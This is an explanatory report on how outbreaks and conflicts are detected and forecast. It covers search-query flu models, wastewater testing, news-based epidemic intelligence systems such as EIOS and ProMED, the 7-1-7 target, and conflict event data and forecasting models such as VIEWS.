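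Kandula and Shaman then corrected each of Google's estimates with a random forest that compared Google's and CDC's figures for the preceding weeks. In a backtest using only data available at the time, this cut the squared error by 44 per cent overall and by 80 per cent in 2012/13, and made the estimates more accurate than the first version of CDC's figures. Google could probably have avoided its worst failure by checking its estimates against CDC's figures every week.

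Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (August 2015) that it would stop running its Flu Trends website and give its search data to CDC and to research groups in New York and Boston. The company told MobiHealthNews that the decision did not reflect any doubts about accuracy (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*).

The best-known successor is ARGO, the model that Yang and colleagues proposed. Its estimate for week *t* is

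$$\hat y_t = \mu + \sum_j \alpha_j\, y_{t-j} + \sum_i \beta_i\, x_{i,t}$$

where the *y* are CDC's figures for earlier weeks, including those from the same season a year before, and each *x* is the volume of one search query. A computer re-estimates all the weights every week from the previous two years. It also adds a penalty for large weights, which sets most of them to zero, so ARGO used on average only 14 of its 100 queries in a given week. If people stop searching for a term when they are ill, it soon drops out.

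ARGO's typical error was 39 per cent smaller than the error from repeating the previous week's figure, while the error of a model using only the CDC's last three figures was 4 per cent smaller. The searches therefore added useful information, as long as the model kept updating how it interpreted them. When H1N1 appeared in spring 2009, ARGO underestimated the first week because it relied on data from past flu seasons, but it corrected itself the following week.

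Even this kind of model depends on the quality of Google's public data, which has declined. Google reports a zero when a search is too rare, and Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, found that the number of zeros in their data jumped by 40 per cent at the start of 2024. Adding the raw data to a model of flu hospital admissions made its forecasts worse. When they grouped similar queries, smoothed out noise and removed long-term trends, the same data improved accuracy by 58 per cent nationally and 24 per cent for individual states. These were again backtests, although the smoothing used only past data.

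### How sewage becomes an estimate

Sewage surveillance relies on infected people shedding virus in faeces, urine and other waste, which they may do before they feel ill or even if they never do. At the treatment plant, a machine usually takes small amounts of sewage over a day and mixes them into a composite sample, because a single scoop depends on who flushed in the last few minutes.

Laboratory technicians concentrate the virus, extract its genetic material, and use PCR to copy a chosen stretch of its genes until there is enough to detect. In digital PCR, a device first divides the sample into thousands of tiny compartments, then counts those in which copying took place. If 2,600 of 26,000 compartments are positive, the average number of copies per compartment at the start was −ln(1 − 0.1), or 0.105, so the sample contained about 2,740 copies. The logarithm accounts for compartments that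 started with more than one copy.

Rain dilutes sewage, so analysts adjust for flow and population. If a plant serving 50,000 people receives 20 million litres a day with 10,000 viral gene copies per litre, that is 4 million copies per person per day. If heavy rain doubles the flow and halves the concentration, the result is still 4 million. Analysts can also divide the reading by the amount of pepper mild mottle virus, a harmless plant virus that people excrete after eating peppers. However, the three-year project *Hospital wastewater surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 identifies intra-hospital dynamics of viral transmission* found no benefit from a similar marker when sampling inside a hospital.

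Estimating the number of patients from the number of copies is much harder. In *Wastewater Surveillance to Track Resurgent Measles Outbreak, Ontario, Canada, 2025*, Corchis-Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2026) sampled the drains of a hospital treating measles patients to estimate how much virus the patients shed. The highest daily estimate per patient was about 20,000 times the lowest.

This uncertainty matters less for estimating the trend. Even if the average amount each patient sheds is unknown, a doubling of the total still means about twice as many patients. Analysts therefore smooth the readings and fit a line to their logarithms, and the slope gives the growth rate. This works only while the average amount per patient stays the same.

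### Where the lead time comes from

*COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) gives two reasons why sewage data can provide an earlier signal than clinical reports: people shed virus before they have symptoms, and the reports arrive late for reasons unrelated to the disease.

How much warning sewage data gives depends heavily on the data it is compared with. Suppose a patient starts shedding a pathogen on day 2, falls ill on day 5, takes a test on day 7 and appears in the official count on day 11. If a treatment plant takes a sample on day 3 and the laboratory reports on day 6, the sewage result arrives five days before the official count. If the patient instead visits an emergency department on day 5 and the health department receives the record on day 6, the sewage result has no lead.

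*The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine* summarises a study of Ottawa and Hamilton, Canada, in which sewage monitoring gave less advance warning of COVID-19 after mass vaccination. Before mass vaccination, coronavirus levels in sewage led diagnosed cases by 5 to 10 days and hospital admissions by 10 to 14 days. Afterwards they no longer led cases, and they led admissions by only 3 to 4 days. Vaccination, new variants and changes in testing overlapped in those years, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered most. In Ottawa, sewage levels tracked admissions more closely after vaccination, with the correlation rising from 0.81 to 0.95.

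Lead-time estimates elsewhere vary widely. *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 for Early Warning of COVID-19 Infection Dynamics* cites published leads of 1 to 28 days. Its own analysis found a 10-day lead with a test for one coronavirus gene but mostly no significant relationship with a test for another. For influenza and the respiratory virus RSV, *Methodic aspects of influenza and respiratory syncytial virus detection in raw wastewater* notes that some researchers calculated a lead of about ten days, but many others could not confirm one. In one study, the sewage data lagged ordinary flu surveillance by a week.

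An early signal does not guarantee a better forecast. In Germany, coronavirus levels in sewage changed up to eight days before hospital admissions did, but adding the sewage data did not significantly improve forecasts of admissions for the following week. As with flu searches, recent official data were already quite good, and forecasts based on past admissions alone had an average error of under 5 per cent.

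Sewage readings, like search queries, need recalibrating. If vaccinated people shed a different amount of virus for each hospital admission, last year's conversion from sewage readings to admissions will be wrong this year. *EpiFlow* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the relationship between shedding and admissions change over time in its forecasting model, much as ARGO keeps adjusting its weights. But this requires a reliable count to calibrate against. In the Ontario measles outbreak, officials thought the true number of cases was 5 to 10 times the reported one. Sewage is hardest to calibrate where few people get tested, although it is also most useful there.

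### Calling a rise

Early-warning systems need a way to tell when a noisy series is really rising. *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy* used a CUSUM, a running total of excesses over an expected level, which health departments also apply to clinic counts. It reports that sewage peaks came on average 5.2 days before peaks in cases, 4.25 days before peaks in hospital admissions and 6 days before peaks in intensive care.

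These figures overstate how early a warning would be. Nobody can recognise a peak until the readings have fallen for a while, and smoothing delays this further. The lead over admissions is also shorter than the lead over cases, which is odd because patients normally test positive before or on admission, so differences of a day or so are probably noise or reporting delay. Comparing peaks also leaves out rises that no wave of illness followed, so it cannot give a false alarm rate.

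For a rare disease the rule is simpler, because any trace of the virus is a signal. Suppose 40 treatment plants test for measles twice a week and one test in 200 is falsely positive. That makes 4,160 tests and about 21 false alarms a year. If the health department waits for two positive tests in a row at the same plant, it can expect a false alarm only about once in ten years. But its warning will come several days later, and it will miss a patient whose virus appears in only one sample.

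### Polio, measles and bird flu

Polio is the disease best suited to this method. Most infected people have no symptoms, but they shed the virus in their stool for four to eight weeks, according to *Integration of poliovirus and enteropathogen sewage surveillance in Dhaka Bangladesh*. By the end of 2023, 86 countries were systematically testing sewage for it. Some strains, called vaccine-derived, descend from the weakened live virus in the oral vaccine and can regain the ability to paralyse. In late 2024, laboratories found related vaccine-derived strains in 16 cities in five European countries. *Detection of Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Type 2 in Wastewater* (Huseynov, Saxentoff and colleagues, 2025) reports no human cases linked to them. Counting these detections as false alarms would be harsh, because the virus was present and the warning is meant to prompt vaccination before anyone is paralysed.

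Sewage testing can provide early warning only in places where it is done. In New York State, the first sign of polio in 2022 was a young adult's paralysis. Even an established testing network can perform poorly. *Environmental Surveillance of Poliovirus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* reports that the country's sampling sites yielded relatively few viruses between 2017 and 2025.

Recent measles outbreaks have given very different results.

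| Outbreak | First sign in sewage | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 2024 | 10 weeks before the first confirmed case | Laboratory tested stored samples a year later |
| Ontario, 2025 | None before the first case | Stored samples may have decayed |
| Colorado, August 2025 | Up to about a week before two reported cases | Only two cases |
| Wisconsin, February 2026, patient A | Result came on the day of the case report | A single case, already isolating at home |
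| Wisconsin, February 2026, patient B | None in eight samples | Test could not recognise the strain |

The ten-week lead in Oregon is impressive if the early traces of measles in sewage came from the outbreak. Falender, Sutton and colleagues studied a community that rarely sought medical care, so hidden spread is plausible (*Retrospective Analysis of Wild-Type Measles Virus in Wastewater During a Measles Outbreak*, 2026). But the early traces were faint, and nobody sequenced them to check whether they matched the later cases. Sewage testing also missed the end of the outbreak, since eight cases came after the last positive sample.

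In Ontario, the level of measles virus in sewage followed reported cases closely, with a correlation of 0.77. The match was best when sewage levels were compared with cases from a week earlier, but only slightly better than with no delay. Some of the virus may have reached the treatment plant late, in waste trucked from storage tanks at farm workers' housing.

The first Wisconsin measles patient came home on 29 January. Pray, Roguet and colleagues (2026), in *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance*, report that the wastewater plant took the positive sample on 2 February and the laboratory had the result on 5 February. Health officials learned of the case later that day, three days after the sample was taken but only a few hours after the result. The samples before and after it were negative, so a rule requiring two positive tests would have missed the patient.

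In the other Wisconsin case, the test itself was miscalibrated. Its developers had designed it from virus sequences available in March 2025, when fewer than 2 per cent of sequences of one measles type, B3, had a mutation in the stretch the test looks for. Among B3 sequences collected between May 2025 and February 2026, 75 per cent had it. Many states used the same test, and negative results would have looked the same whether measles was absent or present with the mutation. The developers released a corrected version on 2 March 2026.

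Another problem is that bird flu in sewage may come from birds rather than people. Falender, Radniecki and colleagues (2025), in *Avian Influenza A(H5) Subtype in Wastewater*, found the H5 type of the virus in an Oregon sample from March 2022, six weeks before the state's first poultry outbreak. The samples had been stored and were tested later, so the finding gave no warning at the time. The detections had no significant link with poultry outbreaks or dairies and were most frequent in two towns near important wild bird habitats.

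*Avian Influenza A (H5) in Wastewater, July 2024 to February 2025* (Sutton, Falender and colleagues, 2025) reports that 212 of 999 wastewater samples were positive for H5, and that by the end of the period every sample was positive. Over the same months, the state laboratory checked 1,745 human influenza A samples and found one H5 case, and all 813 milk samples were negative. The sewage readings were almost entirely false alarms as a warning of human infections, but they may have followed the virus in wild birds quite accurately.

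### Sequencing everything in the sewage

A PCR test detects only the genetic sequences it was designed to find. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can in principle find a mutated virus or one that nobody has seen before. Pray and colleagues report that in Wisconsin, after the standard test had failed, sequencing of the city's sewage found measles virus identical to patient B's. Doctors had already diagnosed the patient, so this was a check on a known case.

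The method's sensitivity depends on what share of the material comes from the virus. Suppose that when one resident in 1,000 is infected, the virus supplies one in every 100 million fragments. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments can then expect ten from the virus. If only one resident in 10,000 is infected, it can expect one, and it has a 37 per cent chance of reading none.

The laboratory must read ten times as many fragments to detect the virus at a tenth of the prevalence, and the cost of sequencing rises roughly in proportion. If infections double every four days, this detects the virus about 13 days earlier. A PCR test for a known virus costs the same however much other material the sewage contains, so sequencing is an expensive way to look for measles and makes more sense for finding unexpected pathogens.

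Recognising an unknown virus is even harder than reading its fragments. Software can match fragments to databases of known viruses, including mutated relatives, but sewage is full of harmless material that matches nothing. One approach is to look for sequences whose share keeps growing from week to week. This takes several samples, and each week of waiting shortens the lead time.

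## Finding outbreaks in news reports and online text

A local newspaper can report unexplained deaths without the sewer, laboratory and virus-specific test that sewage monitoring needs. Health agencies have scanned the news for such reports since the 1990s. They call this event-based surveillance, which means collecting news, rumours and other unstructured reports of possible health threats and checking whether they are true. *A Review of Evaluations of Electronic Event-Based Biosurveillance Systems* estimates that about 65 per cent of first news about infectious disease events comes from informal sources, such as the internet.

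### From an article to a confirmed outbreak

WHO has led the largest such system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), since 2017. According to WHO's *Collaboration*, it processes hundreds of thousands of articles a day from tens of thousands of online sources.

Many of these articles are copies of one another. Software commonly finds copies by cutting each text into overlapping three-word sequences and comparing them. If one article has 200 sequences, another has 220 and they share 180, the overlap is 180/(200 + 220 − 180), or 75 per cent. Software that merges everything above 70 per cent would show analysts one item instead of two. Comparing word sequences fails when a news agency publishes the same story in ten languages, so the software has to translate the articles or compare their meaning.

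Next, the software identifies the disease and place each article is about. EIOS sorts articles into hundreds of categories using keyword lists and rules in many languages, and it also extracts place names. These methods make predictable mistakes, such as treating "football fever" as a symptom or confusing the four countries with "Guinea" in their names.

Analysts then filter the articles by source, category, country and language, and read what remains. At Germany's national public health institute, the Robert Koch Institute, an article becomes a signal if the event it describes could seriously affect public health, is unusual, could spread across borders, could lead to travel or trade restrictions, or is getting a lot of German media coverage. An officer checks each signal against official sources. WHO can also ask the country concerned about an unofficial report, and the International Health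 Regulations of 2005 require the country to respond. The regulations also require governments to report outbreaks of international concern to WHO within 24 hours of discovering them, as *Event-based internet biosurveillance* explains.

Very little of the material survives all these steps.

| Where and when | Items collected | Signals | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO worldwide, per month, 2018 | 500,000 | 5,000 (1% of items) | 300 (6% of signals) |
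| South Korea, June to October 2023 | 99,945 | 2,844 (2.8%) | 425 (15%) |
| WHO Western Pacific region, 2025 | About 520,000 | Almost 2,000 (0.4%) | 81 (4%) |

The first row comes from a presentation by WHO (2018). Ten of the 300 events led to a formal risk assessment, or one assessment for every 50,000 items. The Korean figures are from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea*, and the regional ones are from WHO's *Surveillance in emergencies*. Korea's share of events is high partly because its analysts counted updates on known outbreaks as new events. Many of the discarded items are true reports of something already known rather than false alarms.

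Collecting more articles soon adds little. For two weeks in July 2023, an officer at the Robert Koch Institute screened 1,138 articles from the team's usual 56 sources, while an evaluator screened 35,546 articles from more than 1,000 sources. Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026), in *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, report that the usual sources contained 15 of the 20 signals the team reported in that period, and the larger set contained 16. The larger set also picked up signals a median of half a day earlier. The other four signals came from restricted official channels that news scanners could not read.

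Both hit rates are probably too high, because the 20 signals were the ones the team itself had reported. Any outbreak it missed altogether was left out of the calculation.

### The main systems, and what language models changed

| System | Run by | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| ProMED | International Society for Infectious Diseases | Specialists select and comment on reports, many of them sent in by readers |
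| GPHIN | Public Health Agency of Canada | Software collects news in several languages and analysts review it |
| HealthMap | Boston Children's Hospital | Software sorts reports and puts them on a public map |
| BlueDot | A company in Toronto | Sells alerts, and uses airline data to estimate where a disease will travel |
| EPIWATCH | University of New South Wales, Sydney | Software scans open sources in dozens of languages |
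| EIOS | WHO | Gives governments a shared feed of articles, which includes GPHIN's |
| BEACON | Boston University | Artificial intelligence helps to process reports, experts check them, and anyone can read the results |

Because EIOS takes in articles from GPHIN and posts from ProMED, two systems that report the same outbreak may be relying on one source.

BEACON opened in 2025. That October, WHO launched a second version of EIOS with new artificial intelligence functions, and WHO (2025) reported that more than 110 member states use EIOS. WHO also wants language models to search by meaning instead of keywords, summarise groups of articles, extract case numbers from images and PDF files, and flag unusual patterns. WHO analysts in Africa already have a tool to help them find threats among irrelevant articles, according to the EIOS newsletter.

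These changes could alter the trade-off the German team faced. Reading 34,408 additional articles to find one more signal is a poor use of an epidemiologist's time, but a language model can do it cheaply. If a model kept all 16 signals on the long list and wrongly kept 1 per cent of the irrelevant articles, and each signal appeared in one article, staff would have about 370 articles to read, a third of what they read from the short list.

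A model might discard some real signals. One filter under development at WHO and the Robert Koch Institute learns from articles that analysts have marked as relevant or irrelevant, and reports of an unknown disease may resemble neither. Language models also can't find an outbreak that nobody has written about, so WHO is working on software to transcribe radio broadcasts, which cover places where few people are online.

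### SARS in 2002 and Ebola in 2014

The first known patients with SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a new coronavirus, fell ill in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. On 27 November, GPHIN picked up a Chinese report of a flu outbreak and passed it to WHO. WHO asked China about it in December, and the replies described ordinary influenza. On 10 February 2003, ProMED published a reader's question about rumours of deaths and closed hospitals in the city of Guangzhou. The next day, China told WHO of 305 cases and five deaths. WHO issued its global alert on 12 March, by which time infected guests from a Hong Kong hotel had carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

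GPHIN's report came 105 days before the global alert, but WHO had less usable warning than that because the report described flu during the flu season and China's answers seemed to explain it. ProMED's post was much more specific, but it came only a day before China's report. The revised International Health Regulations addressed part of this problem by allowing WHO to act on unofficial reports and requiring governments to answer its questions about them.

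On 14 March 2014 HealthMap found a report of a mysterious haemorrhagic fever in Guinea, nine days before WHO announced an Ebola outbreak. Supporters of automated scanning celebrated this, but the report was about a statement Guinea's health ministry had made the day before, so HealthMap had no lead over the Guinean government. The first patient had fallen ill in December 2013. Ungchusak, Heymann and Pollack (2019), in *Public Health Surveillance*, blame the three-month delay in identifying the virus for its rapid spread to cities and to Liberia and Sierra Leone.

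### COVID-19, hour by hour

The times below are in Wuhan, which is 13 hours ahead of Boston and New York.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019, afternoon and evening | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals internal notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause, and copies leak online. At 17:43 the doctor Li Wenliang warns former classmates in a private chat. |
| 31 December, early hours | A health official in Taiwan reads the leaked messages on an online forum. |
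| About 08:00 | Marjorie Pollack, an editor at ProMED in New York, starts work on a post after a contact emails her a link to one of the notices. |
| 12:12 | HealthMap's software issues an alert and rates its seriousness 3 out of 5. |
| 12:59 | ProMED publishes Pollack's request for information. |
| Early afternoon | Wuhan's health commission publicly announces 27 cases. WHO's office in China finds the statement on its website. |
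| Later that day | Taiwan asks WHO for information and begins inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan. BlueDot warns its customers. |
| 1 January 2020 | Wuhan closes the seafood market linked to many of the cases. WHO asks China for information. |
| 3 January | China replies to WHO. Police in Wuhan reprimand Li for spreading rumours. |
| 5 January | WHO publishes its first Disease Outbreak News report on the cases. |

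HealthMap was the first of the scanning systems to issue a public alert, 47 minutes before ProMED. But its software gave the cluster a middling score, and its staff took days to recognise how important it was. Pollack had started work about four hours before HealthMap's alert and recognised the resemblance to SARS at once. Both alerts came only an hour or two before Wuhan's public announcement, about three weeks after the first known cases. Both systems depended on the leak, because there had been almost nothing for them to find before 30 December.

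Taiwan was probably the first government outside mainland China to act, though not the first to publish anything. Its official read the same leaked material as everyone else, and inspectors were boarding aircraft within a day. Most governments waited much longer. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, a month after the leak, and many countries took few precautions until March.

### Canada's silenced alerts

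For years GPHIN had sent alerts about possible outbreaks directly to subscribers around the world, including WHO. In late 2018 managers at the Public Health Agency of Canada began to require senior approval for each alert, and the alerts stopped after May 2019. The analysts kept working, and on 31 December 2019 they included the Wuhan cases in their daily report for Canadian officials, but subscribers abroad received no alert about COVID-19. The alerts resumed in August 2020, after the newspaper *The Globe and Mail* had revealed the change.

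The health minister appointed an independent panel, which published its final report in 2021. The panel found that GPHIN had spotted the early reports and promptly told senior managers, but that the system was not working as clearly or smoothly as it should. Its recommendations included a clear procedure for deciding when to issue an alert.

An alert on 31 December would probably have made little difference abroad, because ProMED had already published the news. The change mattered more for outbreaks that only GPHIN's analysts had noticed. An approval step can also weaken a system without lowering its measured hit rate, because the analysts still find the same outbreaks.

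### Comparisons with official reports

The most informative comparison of several systems is *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems*, which tested seven of them on 29 animal outbreaks and human cases of H5N1 bird flu. The best system found 72 per cent of these events before the official notification and the worst found 38 per cent. Together they found 93 per cent, although only two events were found by all seven. The pooled systems detected events an average of 10.2 days before the reports by WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health (13.5 days for animal outbreaks and 6.9 days for human cases). Individual systems had average leads of 2.2 to 7.8 days.

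Most of the systems were better at finding human cases than animal outbreaks. H5N1 was also easy to detect, since journalists knew its name and every human case was newsworthy.

Kim and colleagues found a longer but less meaningful lead in Korea, because they measured it against the date WHO posted each event, which can be well after the event became public. Of 20 events that WHO posted between June and October 2023, Korean analysts had found eight earlier through EIOS, with a median lead of 17 days and a range of 5 to 41. They learned of seven others from WHO's own site and had not classified the remaining five as events. Korea recorded an outbreak of the Nipah virus in India on 12 September, the same day India's health minister announced it publicly. WHO posted it on 28 September, so EIOS gave Korea a lead of 16 days over WHO but none over the Indian government.

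False positives are harder to measure, because an event that appears only in the news may be a mistake or an outbreak that the government never reported. *Dissemination of information in event-based surveillance, a case study of Avian Influenza* therefore labels such events "non-official" instead of false. *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* avoids the problem by comparing HealthMap and EIOS with official influenza data, country by country. It counts a detection as timely if it falls within two weeks of an outbreak's start in the official figures. Kim and colleagues cite its main finding, that the systems work best in high-income countries.

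Defining a signal too broadly can also swamp health workers with false alarms. In a pilot project that asked people to report anyone with three watery stools in a day, one district received 1,500 signals in a year and found no cholera.

The Americas provide some evidence that these systems change how governments behave. The Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional office, trained 17 countries to use EIOS between 2019 and 2023 (PAHO 2025). In the year after training, the share of events that national authorities were the first to detect and report rose from 68 to 85 per cent. Among frequent users, the time to report fell from 14 to 11 days. But only about four countries were frequent users, and they chose how much to use the system, so they may have been improving anyway. The training also overlapped with the pandemic, which led many governments to invest in surveillance.

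### Where nobody writes, or nobody may

Scanning systems find fewer outbreaks where there are few journalists, few people online or a government that punishes people for reporting bad news. Li's reprimand in Wuhan is the best-known example of such punishment. Coverage also varies by language, and EIOS is still adding keywords in languages such as Mongolian and Georgian. Some gaps arise inside the systems. Of the 56 sources on the German team's list, 21 had stopped supplying articles by December 2023, but EIOS marked only five of them as inactive, so the other 16 looked like working sources that had no news.

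The 2026 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo combined several of these problems. The country declared the outbreak on 15 May, but genetic analysis suggests that the virus began spreading in February. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) cites a Congolese Red Cross report of widespread fear around the mining town of Mongbwalu since 30 March, after a series of deaths. WHO received an alert only on 5 May, when four health workers had died there within four days.

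*Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) describes four other suspicious clusters that BEACON had picked up in the region beforehand. On 9 March BEACON asked for information about a suspected Ebola case in North Kivu, next to Ituri, the province where Mongbwalu lies. The health ministry acknowledged the case that evening but never published the test results. The next day BEACON reported a death with bleeding in Kasaï, far to the west. On 30 March it reported a cluster in Burundi that eventually affected 35 people and killed five, and on 22 April it reported three suspected cases in South Sudan. Initial tests were negative in the last three clusters, and nobody has publicly established a cause for any of the four.

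Bhadelia and colleagues do not claim that these clusters belonged to the epidemic. They point out that undiagnosed clusters are common in the region, and that the one in Ituri differed mainly in that it kept growing. An analyst reading about all of them in April would have had no good reason to single one out, so the most useful response would have been to insist on a diagnosis for each.

A diagnosis was hard to get even in Ituri. The first tests there, around the start of May, were negative because the provincial laboratory's standard Ebola test cannot detect the Bundibugyo virus, the rare type behind this epidemic. The measles test in Wisconsin that did not recognise a mutated strain failed in the same way. Doctors had also mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak may have begun in February* (2026). A laboratory in the capital, Kinshasa,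 then found the virus in eight of 13 samples. By that time there were 246 suspected cases and 65 deaths, which Think Global Health calculates is about five times as many as when Guinea's outbreak became public in March 2014.

Clinics and laboratories were also the first to find other recent outbreaks. The previous Congolese Ebola outbreak, in Kasaï in 2025, was discovered after a hospital admitted a pregnant woman with symptoms. Papua New Guinea found vaccine-derived polio in May 2025 by testing the stool of two healthy children. Cambodia identified 11 human cases of H5N1 through laboratory tests in the first half of 2025.

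### Seven days, one day, seven days

The health organisation Resolve to Save Lives proposed the 7-1-7 target in 2021. It gives a country seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, one day to notify the public health authorities and begin an investigation, and seven days to complete the first response measures, such as isolating patients and confirming the diagnosis.

An evaluation published in 2023 examined 41 outbreaks and other health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The countries met the detection target in 54 per cent of them, the notification target in 71 per cent, the response target in 49 per cent, and all three in 27 per cent. Detection was often delayed in clinics where staff did not suspect an unusual disease. The real record is probably worse, because undetected outbreaks are not counted.

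PAHO has adopted the target for the Americas, to be met by 2031. Its starting figures for 2025 are 18, 31 and 16 days. Notification is the slowest step, and news scanning can shorten it by prompting officials to ask questions. In the Western Pacific, WHO reports that the time between a threat emerging and being officially notified fell from 20 days in 2023 to 48 hours in 2025. WHO does not give the number of events behind these figures. If more of the 2025 events were single bird flu cases, which laboratories can identify quickly, the average would fall without countries getting any better at finding unknown diseases.

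A 7-1-7 score can depend heavily on when it is calculated, as the Ebola epidemic shows. In May, the first known patient was a health worker who had fallen ill around 24 April, which put the time to detection at about 11 days, not far outside the target. By August, the evidence pointed to a start in mid or late February, which put it at nine to 11 weeks.

### Detection within 24 hours by 2030

On 12 October 2026 WHO launched a five-year strategy for its Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence in Berlin, which hosts EIOS. Its aim is for every country to be able, by 2030, to detect and understand new health threats within 24 hours of their appearance. allAfrica's *WHO Pandemic Hub Sets Ambitious Goal to Detect New Outbreaks* (2026) describes its five programmes, one of which is EIOS, now in use in more than 125 member states. The others are a network for sequencing pathogens, a group of more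 than 2,000 modellers and data scientists, a programme that strengthens surveillance in more than 83 countries, and a new one for secure data systems.

Taken literally, the goal is impossible for many diseases. People infected with Ebola usually take between two and 21 days to develop symptoms, so no clinic or newspaper could notice the first infection within a day. The goal makes more sense if the 24 hours start when a patient with an unusual illness reaches a clinic. Even then, it is far stricter than the 7-1-7 target, which most events in the five-country evaluation did not meet.

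More news scanning would help with only part of the task. People in Mongbwalu were already alarmed at the end of March, and software that transcribes local radio might have detected their alarm weeks before WHO heard of it. But "understanding" the threat required a laboratory test that could detect the Bundibugyo virus. Of the five programmes, the sequencing network comes closest to supplying such a test.

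## Forecasting armed conflict and unrest from event data

News reports are also the main source of data for forecasting wars and protests. Researchers turn reports of clashes, threats and marches into event data, which are tables in which each row records who did what to whom, where and when. They then use forecasting models to look for patterns in these tables that preceded past violence.

### Turning news into rows

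Suppose a news agency reports that police in Nairobi fired tear gas at striking teachers on Monday. Coding software records the actor (police), the target (teachers), the place and the date, and chooses the type of action from a fixed list. Many data sets also score each type of action on the Goldstein scale, from −10 for the most hostile to +10 for the most cooperative.

GDELT, the largest of these data sets, goes back to 1979 and updates every 15 minutes. The Integrated Conflict Early Warning System (ICEWS) began as a project of the US military's research agency. It was more selective than GDELT and stopped publishing new data in 2023. Its successor, POLECAT, uses neural networks to classify what an article is about, whereas the older software mostly matched names and verbs against dictionaries.

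The software often records events that never happened, for example when an article commemorates an old riot or describes a "battle" between football clubs. It also often records one march several times, because newspapers give different dates or name different streets. In 2016 Wei Wang, Ryan Kennedy and colleagues checked protest records against the articles they came from. About four fifths of the ICEWS records described a real protest, but only about a fifth of GDELT's did.

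Other data sets rely on people to read the reports. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) records only events in which somebody died, while ACLED, a non-profit organisation that updates its data weekly, also includes peaceful protests and clashes without deaths. Human coders rarely record events that did not happen, but they miss those that nobody reported. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, review the evidence and conclude that the places and death tolls in such data are accurate enough for forecasting. The amount of unreported violence is much harder to establish, because it depends on what editors find newsworthy and on whether information can reach a reporter. If an army cuts the phone lines before an offensive, for example, the data may show little or no violence that month.

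### Four variables and a two-year horizon

The Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded group of academics, used hardly any news. Its best-known model, which Jack Goldstone and colleagues published in 2010, forecasts the start of civil wars, genocides and collapses of democratic government two years ahead.

The researchers matched each country where instability began between 1955 and 2003 with stable countries from the same region and year. They then fitted a logit model, a type also used for banking crises, and found that they needed only four variables: the type of government, infant mortality compared with the world average, armed conflict in several neighbouring countries, and official discrimination against a minority. Type of government mattered most, and the riskiest type was a partial democracy in which rival factions fought for control of the state.

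The model distinguished unstable countries from stable ones with more than 80 per cent accuracy, but instability is rare. If instability began in three of 160 countries a year, and the model had a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 20 per cent, only about 7 per cent of its warnings would be correct. That is good enough for choosing which countries analysts should study closely, but not for deciding to evacuate an embassy.

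In 2020 Drew Bowlsby, Erica Chenoweth and colleagues retested the model over a longer period. Its accuracy had varied considerably over the decades and had peaked between 1995 and 2004, the period Goldstone and colleagues had used for their out-of-sample test. It did relatively badly in later years. The Arab uprisings of 2011, which broke out in autocracies, explained only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time. A model can therefore do well in an out-of-sample test and still become less accurate later, much as Google's flu model did after a good first winter.

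### VIEWS: deaths by country and grid cell

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) produces a monthly map instead of a yearly list of countries. According to Uppsala University, which runs it with the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the forecasts reach up to three years ahead and cover every country, plus a finer grid in Africa and the Middle East. The grid has 13,110 cells, each half a degree wide, or about 55 kilometres near the equator.

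VIEWS used to forecast only whether violence would reach a certain level. The version its team developed in 2021 and 2022 was the first to forecast the number of deaths, according to ViEWS's *Technical report presenting the new prediction model* (2022). The inputs include past deaths in the cell and its surroundings, population, geography, natural resources, climate and some economic data. For each month ahead, separate models learn how the inputs relate to later deaths, and VIEWS combines their results.

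The tree-based model by Mittermaier and colleagues, which uses data from VIEWS, combines two models to make a forecast. A classifier first estimates the chance that anyone will die in fighting in a given cell and month. A second model, trained only on months with deaths, estimates how many people would die if there were any deaths. The forecast consists of 1,000 numbers. If the chance of any deaths is 3 per cent, 970 of them are zero and 30 come from the second model. This gives the user a range of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

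Past deaths dominate such forecasts because almost no other data vary from month to month and from district to district. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the border between Kenya and Somalia, where the VIEWS forecast for the first half of 2023 looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's violence. It predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 cells, but only seven cells exceeded that number, so at most 37 per cent of those predictions were correct. A rival model, which compares the shape of recent violence with similar past episodes, predicted more than seven deaths in each of eight cells.

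### Two competitions against doing nothing

The VIEWS team has twice invited outsiders to compete at forecasting months that had not yet happened. In the first competition, teams had data up to August 2020 and predicted how the number of deaths in African countries and grid cells would change between October 2020 and March 2021. According to *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), most of the entries did worse than a rule that always predicted no change.

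The scoring was partly responsible. One measure penalised forecasts that got the direction of change wrong, and no country-level entry beat the no-change rule on it. The independent judges thought this measure unduly favoured the rule and based their awards on squared errors, on which some entries did better. The competition also measured changes on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 0 to 10 deaths counted as much as one from 10 to 120. The average of all entries was more accurate than the typical entry but less accurate than the best individual models.

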